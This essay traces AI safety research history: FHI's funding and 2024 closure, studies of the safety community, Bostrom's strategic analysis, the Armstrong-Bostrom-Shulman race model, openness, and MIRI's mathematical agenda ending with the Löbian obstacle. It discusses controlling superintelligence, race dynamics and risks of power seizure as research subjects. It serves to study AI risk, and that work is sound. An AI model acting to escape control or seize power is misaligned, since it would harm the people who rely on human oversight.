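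Sandberg puts the Martin School's share of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 at 60%, with another 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares total 100%, so they must exclude research grants, such as the European Union's money for work on human enhancement and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants programme. The European Research Council also gave €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Funders gave much of this money for work on specific subjects. Sandberg calls the insurance work useful but "not a natural fit".

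Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the total that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given up to 2016, and at the time it was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI let researchers form their own subgroups, started a two-year programme for young researchers and paid for doctoral students. By late 2019 it had filled all the space it could find with desks.

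In 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from raising money and hiring, so a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. The freeze was particularly damaging because FHI needed new hires to maintain its size. It employed people on contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered extensions to only about 30% of them. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

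Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of effort called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also blames FHI for neglecting university politics, making several serious missteps in its dealings with other parts of the university, and keeping an informal structure for too long as it grew.

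Almost everything known about the dispute comes from FHI's side, and Oxford has given no comparable account. A university spokesperson told Cherwell, the student newspaper, that Oxford had taken a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution, but gave no reason for closing it. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, attributes the closure to the Faculty's decisions but relies on FHI's own statement and Sandberg's report for the details. Cherwell also mentioned a controversy surrounding Bostrom and the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The freeze began before both events, so neither can explain it, although they may have influenced the decision in 2023.

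The largest group to come out of FHI had left by then. Allan Dafoe set it up in 2017 as FHI's Governance of AI Program, because a technical solution would not be enough if developers failed to use it. It became FHI's biggest team, then left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. It has 40 people on the 2025 list, as many as all of FHI had at its peak.

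FHI also helped start other groups while it was still growing. Its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre and the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre both started in 2016, and Sandberg says they connected FHI with AI engineers and policymakers. The second centre was meant for strategic analysis of AI, and one participant in an online discussion about such research suggested that it list specific open problems, since newcomers to strategy had no equivalent of the lists available to technical researchers.

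Other people took FHI's ideas into companies. AI Watch connects Jan Leike with FHI, MIRI and Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage with FHI and OpenAI.

### How the community shares its beliefs

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) discuss this movement of people between companies, universities and policy groups in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Because its members work in so many places, this community steadily influences public debate about AI.

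Ahmed and colleagues examine four parts of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. She decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time reading safety papers on the same forums that helped persuade her the problem was important. Career advice and prizes can bring more people to the same questions. Grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to many groups in the community sped this up in 2022, but the fund dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

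Ahmed and colleagues think that anyone judging the community's claims needs to understand this culture. That seems right, because if a hundred people agree on a forecast after reading the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements. It doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, however. The researchers also deliberately left out other communities, including AI ethics researchers, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Other academic fields also recruit students, recommend careers and award prizes.

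The people studied have said little in reply, at least under the LessWrong post of the paper's abstract and introduction. One reader had trouble finding the "actual main takeaway", and the rest of the short exchange was about formatting. No commenter disputed or accepted the findings.

People close to the field have raised similar concerns. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts, among other things, whether their community had made any big mistakes. The interviewer told them to defer to other people's opinions as little as possible, which suggests that deference was a known problem. The questions changed as the interviews went on, so the answers are not a proper survey. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a piece of journalism, suggests that researchers who formed their own intellectual community outside universities avoided academia's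 drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths.

### Safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller describe AI safety research as concerned with controlling powerful systems and AI ethics research as concerned with fairness and present harms. Critics of safety research say that worrying about speculative catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Engineers, for their part, complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model.

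Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in their collection, to see whether safety and ethics researchers work together. Of all collaborations, 83.1% were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a collaboration between the fields counts only once in the overall figure but counts in both of the separate ones. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, the separate figures imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within a single field.

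The sum works out exactly, so it leaves no room for collaborations with "mixed" authors, whose papers matched keywords from both fields, although these authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left them out of this calculation or to have assigned each of them to one side. If they left the mixed authors out, they removed the people most likely to connect the two fields, and the 83.1% figure overstates the division.

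Roytburg and Miller have weaker evidence for their claim that the connections between safety and ethics researchers depend on a few people. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two groups, where each person in a chain has written with the next. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of these chains. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few authors, whatever their field, having many collaborators. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the 58% figure to zero, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility, but it had the same effect in the shuffled network.

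The distances between researchers are better evidence of a division. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest.

The collection contains only conference papers from 2020 onwards, with no preprints, journal articles or company technical reports. It therefore covers the people who started the subject much less well than the machine learning researchers who took it up later.

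## The case for strategic analysis first

Someone who wants to help with the control problem could prove theorems about safe machines, publish useful code, lobby governments or try to slow the development of computer chips. Researchers at FHI thought it was often unclear whether such an action would help or do harm, so they wanted to find that out before putting much effort into it. They called this work strategic analysis, or macrostrategy when it concerned humanity's long-term prospects as a whole.

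The idea was older than FHI's research on AI. Sandberg quotes an April 2006 progress report in which Bostrom said the institute would choose questions that people could analyse and where new insights would most help humanity navigate the future. Its members discussed how to set priorities among the first things they took up, and they accepted that they should leave many worthwhile subjects to other people or to the future.

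### Three tests for choosing work

The last chapter of *Superintelligence* turns this attitude into an argument. According to *Superintelligence 29*, the reading group's notes on that chapter, Bostrom proposes three tests for choosing what to work on. The examples here are invented:

- **The work has a deadline.** A discovery mostly brings forward the date when people learn something. If one mathematician proves a theorem in 2014 that another would have proved in 2034, the world has it for 20 extra years, and for most theorems not much depends on those years. Later people, or machines, will also be better at proving theorems. But a method for controlling a superintelligence is worth very little if it arrives a year after the machine.
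- **The work is good in many scenarios and on many moral views.** Helping one company get ahead is good only if that company turns out to be careful. A method of control that any company could use is good whoever gets ahead.
- **Extra effort achieves a lot.** The tenth person to study a neglected question will usually add more than the ten-thousandth person to study a popular one.

Bostrom concludes that strategic analysis and capacity building look like especially good aims. Capacity means people and donors who take the future seriously and can act when new information arrives, and a research culture in which people notice important arguments and pass them on. He also quotes a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't.

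Strategic analysis easily meets the deadline test, since it is only useful before people make the decisions it informs. It probably also met the test of extra effort in 2014, because so few people were doing it. It is less obvious that it is good in many scenarios. Knowing more usually helps, but one of FHI's own results, described below, is that some kinds of knowledge make a race more dangerous.

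Other work meets the tests too. Bostrom also listed technical safety research and the promotion of good practice among AI researchers as work that might be cost-effective. So his argument supports giving strategic analysis a large share of the effort, but not postponing everything else until the analysis is finished. MIRI, which had done some strategic research, turned to mathematics in 2013.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought there was no deadline to worry about. He compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might matter in hundreds of years but that nobody could usefully work on yet. A member of the reading group thought this somewhat reasonable for technical work, but argued that an overcrowded Mars would give clear signs of trouble, whereas people might not recognise the moment when safety work becomes possible,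 and that moment might come too late for the work to do any good. The member suggested that sceptics could name a test in advance, such as an AI system reaching some level of human-like performance, and agree to take the problem seriously once a system passed it.

### Arguments that keep changing direction

The main aim of strategic analysis is to find crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that would overturn conclusions about what to do rather than just adjust them. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Bostrom (2014) described a hiker who is carefully working out the best direction to walk and how much water to pour away. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes this work worthless because it all relied on the needle.

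A more serious example in the talk is whether to spend more on nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom. Some of the steps come from Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

| Consideration | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it |
| Armies or terrorists could use it to make weapons of mass destruction | Don't fund it |
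| If it is possible, somebody will develop it, and irresponsible people would make it more dangerous | Fund it |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare | Don't add funding |
| Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project begins, and a project that begins earlier takes longer | Start one immediately |
| Superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so superintelligence should come first | Oppose funding |
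| Opposition would annoy scientists, and a small group can't change national funding much anyway | Work with the scientists on safeguards |

A person could stop at any of these rows and have a respectable argument for what they were doing. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder, and he saw no clear reason to think this one was complete.

People who want a healthy family and a good career meet fewer of these reversals. Bostrom suggests this is because billions of people have already tried for those things and learnt from the results, while nobody has comparable experience of influencing the next billion years. He also thought humanity might be approaching a turning point such as superintelligence, close enough to see its outline but too far away to know what to do about it.

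This way of thinking can lead to strange conclusions. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone some time. He says the list may well make the world worse, because its main effect could be to speed up AI.

It is hard to follow a method that can't justify even a mailing list, and Bostrom's practical advice is milder. He advises people to avoid hasty, irreversible actions and to keep looking for missing considerations. When they find a striking new argument, they should change their estimates by less than it seems to warrant, since another may follow. He also recommends building up civilisation's ability to think about such questions, though he admits that someone could discover a crucial consideration against even this.

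### Choosing which technology comes first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea on the EA Forum, discusses the objection that this is futile because people will eventually develop any feasible technology. Bostrom rejects this objection because people may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, even if all of them eventually do. This is why the table on nanotechnology focuses on whether superintelligence arrives before nanotechnology.

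Applying this idea requires deciding whether more of a given thing is good or bad. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom offered some tentative guesses. He wanted faster progress on the control problem, biological ways of improving human thinking, and international peace. He wanted slower progress in nanotechnology, synthetic biology and computer hardware, and he wanted AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would. He leaned against more funding for whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), though his colleagues disagreed on this among themselves. He found it very difficult to tell whether faster economic growth was good or bad.

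Bostrom argued against faster hardware because it would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build AI by brute force without understanding what they were doing. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, also mentions his point that better hardware led to personal computers, then to the internet, and so to the community that came up with many of the ideas in his book. He thought, however, that existing hardware was already good enough for a great many tools that help people communicate and deliberate.

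Some technologies could also do both harm and good. Synthetic biology could help someone make a plague, but it could also help with the improvements to human thinking that Bostrom wanted. People can agree to slow dangerous technologies much more easily than they can agree on which ones are dangerous.

### A race between two teams

FHI's clearest mathematical work on these questions is a model of a race to build powerful AI. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much safety each team will give up to be first. The paper appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

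Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

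Suppose that there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is greater by *d*. The leader chooses safety *s*, and the trailing team compares two options:

- **Winning.** To overtake the leader, the trailing team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d*.
- **Losing.** The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the trailing team then gets 1 − *e*. Losing is therefore worth (1 − *e*)*s*.

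The trailing team has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while staying ahead, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The trailing team then gets 0.2 from either winning or losing, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the trailing team would get 0.4 from winning and only 0.3 from losing, so it would cut its precautions and overtake.

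If both teams took full precautions, the leader would still win, and there would be no risk of disaster. The leader would get 1 and the trailing team 0.5, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 in the race. Both would gain from an agreement to take full precautions, if they could trust each other to keep it.

Armstrong and colleagues also looked at races in which teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, the race depends mostly on skill, and when it is small, a team can gain more by dropping precautions. This table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster in some example races:

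| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. They can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the outcome, and it probably wouldn't. But a team that knows it is just behind a rival can be sure that a small cut would put it ahead, and the rival has to respond to that threat.

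Once teams know their own capability, it is less clear whether they should share what they know. Secrecy is safer when enmity is high and µ is large enough (fourth row), but openness can be safer when enmity is low and µ is small (first row).

More teams usually make the danger worse. The exception is in the last two rows, where adding teams lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1% if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

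Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. A later paper, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), extended the model to one way of doing this, in which firms promise to share any enormous profits they later make from AI. Teams then have less reason to take risks, because they expect a share of their rivals' profits.

The model shows how a disaster could become likely even though every team would prefer to avoid one. These percentages are not estimates of the real danger, because the model assumes a single winner and the same enmity between all teams, and it includes no government that could stop the race.

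### Openness and the size of the lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered whether AI developers should publish their work by looking at how publishing would affect two problems. The first is the control problem. The second, which he called the political problem, is how to get the people or institutions that own superintelligent machines to use them for the common good.

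In the short run, he thought openness was mostly good because more people could use existing techniques cheaply. His main worry was that it would later narrow the leader's lead over other developers. Suppose developers can only finish a control method once the rest of the machine works, and finishing it takes another six months. A developer with a two-year lead could stop for those six months and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind someone who may be less careful. A developer with a small lead would face the same problem if a safe machine ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

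In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, a set of slides from the same year, Bostrom guessed that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead with little openness, a few months ahead with a lot of it, and not ahead at all if everyone shared everything. The control and governance problems interact because the technical facts determine how large a lead a developer needs, while policy affects how large a lead anyone has.

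Allan Dafoe (2017), the political scientist who founded FHI's governance programme, described a more hopeful version of the same point in a talk. He discussed the conjecture that alignment isn't very hard if developers have time to test the final system, as companies test a drug, but is almost impossible if they don't. If so, preventing a race might do more for safety than another technical discovery.

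There are good arguments for openness too. Outside researchers may notice dangers that a project's own staff miss, since people fool themselves more easily about whether a machine is safe than about what it can do. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep all the benefits. Elon Musk used a related argument for founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

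Bostrom doubted that many machines of similar strength would keep one another in check, as some people hoped. Having many competing humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet, and machines built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

The race model shows why the overall effect of openness is hard to judge. Openness shrinks the gap *d*, but it also reduces rivals' enmity *e* if it convinces them that they will share the benefits, and the leader's safety depends on the ratio *d*/*e*. In the earlier race, the chance of disaster was 60%. If openness cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.05 and changes nothing else, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If it also cuts enmity from 0.5 to 0.1, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

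Bostrom's view of openness depended on what developers would share. He thought they should share their safety techniques, and he generally welcomed openness about their goals. He was more worried about source code and scientific results, but mainly in the final stages of development, so in the slides he recommended "openness for now". But he noticed that if developers can stop sharing whenever they like, their openness today is not a believable promise to share the benefits later.

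In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) addressed another difficulty, that people disagree about what policy should achieve. Without trying to settle the disagreement, they asked in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should move people's views, wherever those views start. For example, people who care a lot about economic equality and people who care little about it might both have reason to give equality more weight than they do now. Both might also have stronger reasons than usual to want countries to cooperate, because failing to cooperate could be catastrophic. This method gives people standards for judging a policy, but someone still has to design the policy.

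### Guesswork and robustness

An obvious objection to this work is that much of it is guesswork. Nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies or knows how long the last stage of safety work would take. Bostrom and colleagues say they are assuming that superintelligence will arrive this century, and suggest that sceptical readers treat their paper as an intellectual exercise. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race in which unsafe developers move faster, goes further and argues that people need models because they lack data.

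A defender of the objection might find this reply only partly convincing, because a model can show what follows from a guess without showing that the guess is right.

A model built on guesses can still show which guesses matter most. Supporters of a race to AGI often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives governments a choice between pausing and racing with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The better choice then depends largely on how bad it would be to come second. The 15% is still a guess, but people can argue about whether second place means a smaller share of the profits or subordination to a rival power.

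A strategic analysis is also hard to check. Anyone can check the algebra in the race model, but that won't show whether real companies behave like the teams in it. Superintelligence may arrive only once, so strategists can't try again with a different policy.

One response is to break the large questions into smaller, answerable ones. *List of multipolar research projects*, from the small research group AI Impacts, came out of a January 2015 workshop about worlds with several powerful AI systems or developers instead of one. It lists 31 projects, about a third of them marked as relatively concrete. Researchers could find out how often the leading team in a software market loses its lead, whether past progress in AI came in jumps, or whether the controls that countries use for nuclear and biological weapons would work for AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, had also compiled a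 list of strategy questions. Historical records can settle some of these questions, but combining the answers into advice still takes judgement.

Members of the reading group raised a more technical objection to the second of Bostrom's tests. He prefers work that is good in many scenarios, but they argued that someone who wants to do the most good should choose whatever has the highest expected value. Suppose one project is certain to produce a benefit of 10, while another has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of causing a harm of 50. The risky project has an expected value of 60 − 20 = 40, so avoiding it seems timid.

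The member who made this objection also suggested a reply, which is that people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms. If the true chance of success is 30%, the risky project has an expected value of 30 − 35 = −5, and the safe one is better. Preferring robust work then corrects for bad estimates and doesn't conflict with maximizing expected value. The member complained that Bostrom's book had not made this case. Bostrom comes closer in his 2014 talk, where he advises distrusting large changes in expected value. However, the correction can go too far, since almost any ambitious project does harm in some scenario.

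### Strategic analysis after FHI

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, now does much of this kind of work. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people can start preparing today, for instance by spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Spreading access helps guard against a small group seizing power, but it may make the control problem harder. Bostrom guessed in 2014 that the leading project should be many years ahead so that it has time to slow down, and wider access could shrink that lead.

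Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* is more practical than most of FHI's work, because it lists organisations that somebody could set up. Bostrom's tests are still recognisable in it. One proposal is a coalition of AI researchers who would agree to act together if their employers crossed certain lines. The coalition would need to form soon, because these researchers are hard to replace now but will lose most of their influence once machines can do their jobs. Forethought is much less sure that the governance of outer space matters yet, so it is paying for a six-month fellowship to help find out.

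Researchers have also kept developing the race model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and encourage secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies its own model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, reports that hidden capabilities make an agreed pace harder to sustain.

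This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because the two results concern different situations. In the 2013 model, teams can't make agreements, so knowledge only helps them see when cutting corners would benefit them. Companies that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are doing so. Armstrong and colleagues noted in a footnote that secrecy could make it harder to build trust. Forethought proposes using AI systems as trusted go-betweens to check that each side is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets to the other.

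Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises a later paper on timing, in which Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and finds that reaching AGI relatively quickly is often best for them. He had already explained why in the paper on openness. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, and a superintelligence might be able to save many of those people. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care much more about avoiding extinction than about a few years' delay. People who agree about all the facts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about timing if they disagree about whose interests count.

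Forethought's most ambitious idea is to have AI systems do macrostrategy themselves. It thinks that getting useful work from them even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal, and it wants plans for increasing such research a hundredfold. But developers train AI systems most easily on problems with checkable answers, and Forethought admits that correct answers are hard to find in macrostrategy. It suggests collecting judgements from people such as philosophy graduate students, and expects useful training to require dozens of times more judgements than researchers have gathered so far.

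## The case for turning the problem into mathematics

Anyone with enough training can check a proof, which makes mathematical work easier to verify than strategic analysis. Early in 2013, MIRI decided to spend most of its effort on the parts of the control problem that mathematicians could prove something about. It still aimed to build a Friendly AI, but nobody could do that yet, so the mathematicians would study simplified, idealised machines.

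### Why MIRI chose mathematics

MIRI had previously spent much of its time on public outreach, including an annual conference, and on teaching people to think more rationally. By April, when MIRI (2013) explained the new plan on its blog, other organisations had taken over the conference and the teaching. MIRI left most of the remaining outreach to FHI and to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, because it couldn't match the prestige of their universities. It divided its own research into three kinds:

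- **Expository research** explains ideas that specialists already have but haven't written up clearly. One of MIRI's examples was Chalmers's 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion.
- **Strategic research** is the work that FHI called strategic analysis, and the two institutes often did it together.
- **Friendly AI research** tries to solve the technical problems of designing a machine that improves itself and keeps humane values.

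MIRI called some problems in Friendly AI research philosophical because nobody could yet state them clearly. One was how to work out what people would value if they had thought about it more. MIRI hoped researchers would gradually turn such questions into mathematics, as they had done with earlier ones. People had talked about information for centuries before Claude Shannon defined it mathematically in 1948, after which engineers could calculate how much of it a telephone line can carry.

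MIRI thought that more strategic research would be valuable but hard to buy. Few people had the necessary knowledge, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written up clearly. MIRI also believed it had an advantage in Friendly AI theory, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop it. Finally, mathematicians can take an interest in a clear problem without sharing MIRI's opinions about the future, while a reader who rejects, say, the orthogonality thesis may stop reading a strategic paper. When MIRI posted a draft of a recent result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on it within hours.

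In a later review of the year on MIRI's blog, its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that strategic research had become slow. He said it might take ten doctoral theses to produce evidence that favours one answer to an important strategic question over another by two to one, enough to move someone from 50% confidence in that answer to 67%. One MIRI researcher, Carl Shulman, was still due to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy.

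These are mostly reasons to expect progress in mathematics, and they don't show that the progress would make AI safer. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky gave a more direct reason. He thought civilisation wasn't solving the problem and probably wouldn't start, so MIRI should solve it. He doubted that giving a list of results to a careless AGI project decades later would make its machine safe. The developers would have to design for safety from the beginning, so somebody needed to work out the theory first.

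Muehlhauser's reasons were more varied. He thought some strategic insights would come only from technical work. For example, he wanted to know how many designs for a nearly Friendly AI would be worse than a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and he did not expect to settle this "from a philosopher's chair". A machine that almost shares human values might keep people alive in misery, which would not help a machine make paperclips. If such near misses are likely, trying to build a Friendly AI and failing could be worse than never trying.

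After the change of plan, a critic asked him online what strategic information the mathematics had produced. "Very little so far," he answered, adding that MIRI had not been doing it for long. He still hoped to learn how hard the mathematics was, what kinds of researchers it needed, how much of it outsiders could do, and whether any of the problems were dangerous enough to keep secret. The critic thought this was a risky way to find out, because some of the people MIRI attracted might become more interested in making AI powerful than in making it safe, and MIRI would have no way to stop them.

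Two other participants in the recorded conversation had doubts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, wasn't sure mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also thought developers might be able to add safety later, if researchers had done enough technical work by then. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked about a vision system that recognises objects by statistical methods nobody fully understands. He did not see why including it would make a larger AI system dangerous.

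Yudkowsky was willing to include it as long as it only supplied beliefs about the world and did not decide how the system should change itself. He wanted more rigour in the parts that control actions and self-modification, where one mistake could permanently change what the system is trying to do. Tests were not enough for those parts. A thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next one if conditions stay the same, but a machine that becomes superintelligent will face conditions that nobody could test.

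### Workshops and an agenda

To produce mathematics, MIRI brought a few researchers together for workshops lasting a week or more. A trial in November 2012 worked surprisingly well, so MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. These details come from MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Logic with probabilities | A way for a formal system to describe its own probabilities almost exactly |
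| April 2013 | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible | Progress on three problems, including self-modification |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | Self-modification and uncertainty about mathematics | A blog post, and less progress per day than in April |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory | Some progress on existing theories, and new test problems |
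| November 2013 | 11 | 1 week, at FHI in Oxford | As in July | Ideas that the next workshop developed |
| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | As in July | Seven technical reports |

In April, MIRI expected the later workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. Most were larger, so they may have cost more. MIRI also used the workshops to try out possible employees, and it planned to hire two participants in 2014. At the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was its only full-time researcher, and the other four staff kept the organisation running.

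Thirty-five researchers, nearly all under 30, attended the 2013 workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three were assistant professors or above. Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined. This was a modest achievement, since the earlier work consisted of three somewhat technical papers and some non-technical and philosophical writing.

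The workshops gave less support to the idea that mathematicians could help without sharing MIRI's concerns. They led to less independent research than Muehlhauser had hoped. He concluded that researchers made more progress when they approached the problems from the perspective of Friendly AI, because someone who only wants an interesting theorem can spend all day on a question near the important one instead. Senior researchers complained that MIRI's work wasn't formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

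AI researchers who had heard about the risks from FHI and others were also asking what they and their students could do. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) promised them an overview of the open problems. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided the subject into three parts. One was about specifying values, and another was about agents that tolerate errors, which includes corrigibility. The longest was about making agents highly reliable, and it had four topics:

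- **Realistic world-models.** An agent has to reason about a world that contains the agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, later surveyed the difficulties. The usual theories treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, the way someone playing a video game is outside the game.
- **Decision theory.** If an agent's program determines what it will do, what does it mean for the agent to consider doing something else?
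- **Logical uncertainty.** An agent may know exactly what a program does and still not have had time to work out the result.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent may need to decide whether to trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it can't predict. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge.

### Why a machine can't prove its successor safe

Vingean reflection led to MIRI's best-known obstacle. An agent may build a similar agent, which builds another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* compares this repeating pattern to laying tiles. A self-improving machine does something similar whenever it replaces itself with a new version. The makers want the pattern to preserve the original goal.

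Suppose the planner from the earlier example, which a firm has told to cut costs, is built to act only when it can prove that the action will not bankrupt the firm. It writes its proofs in a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The planner has now designed a faster successor that will follow the same requirement and also use *T*. Before switching the successor on, the planner must prove that doing so will not bankrupt the firm.

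It can't check the successor's decisions one at a time, because the successor will face situations that the planner hasn't foreseen. The planner needs a general argument, and there is an obvious one:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. If there is a proof in *T* that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, anything the successor does will be safe.

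The planner can confirm line 1 by reading the successor's code. But it would have to prove line 2 in *T*, and Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this impossible. This is true even though line 2 looks harmless, since the planner already relies on *T* for everything it does.

Write Prov(*X*) for "there is a proof of *X* in *T*", and *T* ⊢ *X* for the fact that *T* proves *X*. In the form given by *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the theorem is:

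If *T* ⊢ (Prov(*X*) → *X*), then *T* ⊢ *X*.

In words, *T* can prove "if there is a proof of *X*, then *X* is true" only when it can also prove *X* itself.

Now let *X* be the claim that giving away all the firm's money is safe. Line 2 covers every action, so a planner that could prove line 2 could also prove that if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove *X*. The same reasoning works for any other action, so the planner could prove that every action is safe, and its proofs would be useless for telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

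The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Suppose that *T* proves Prov(*X*) → *X*, and that a larger system consists of *T* plus the assumption that *X* is false. The larger system can prove that *T* has no proof of *X*. Adding "*X* is false" to *T* causes a contradiction only if *T* proves *X*, so the larger system has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that *T* proves *X*.

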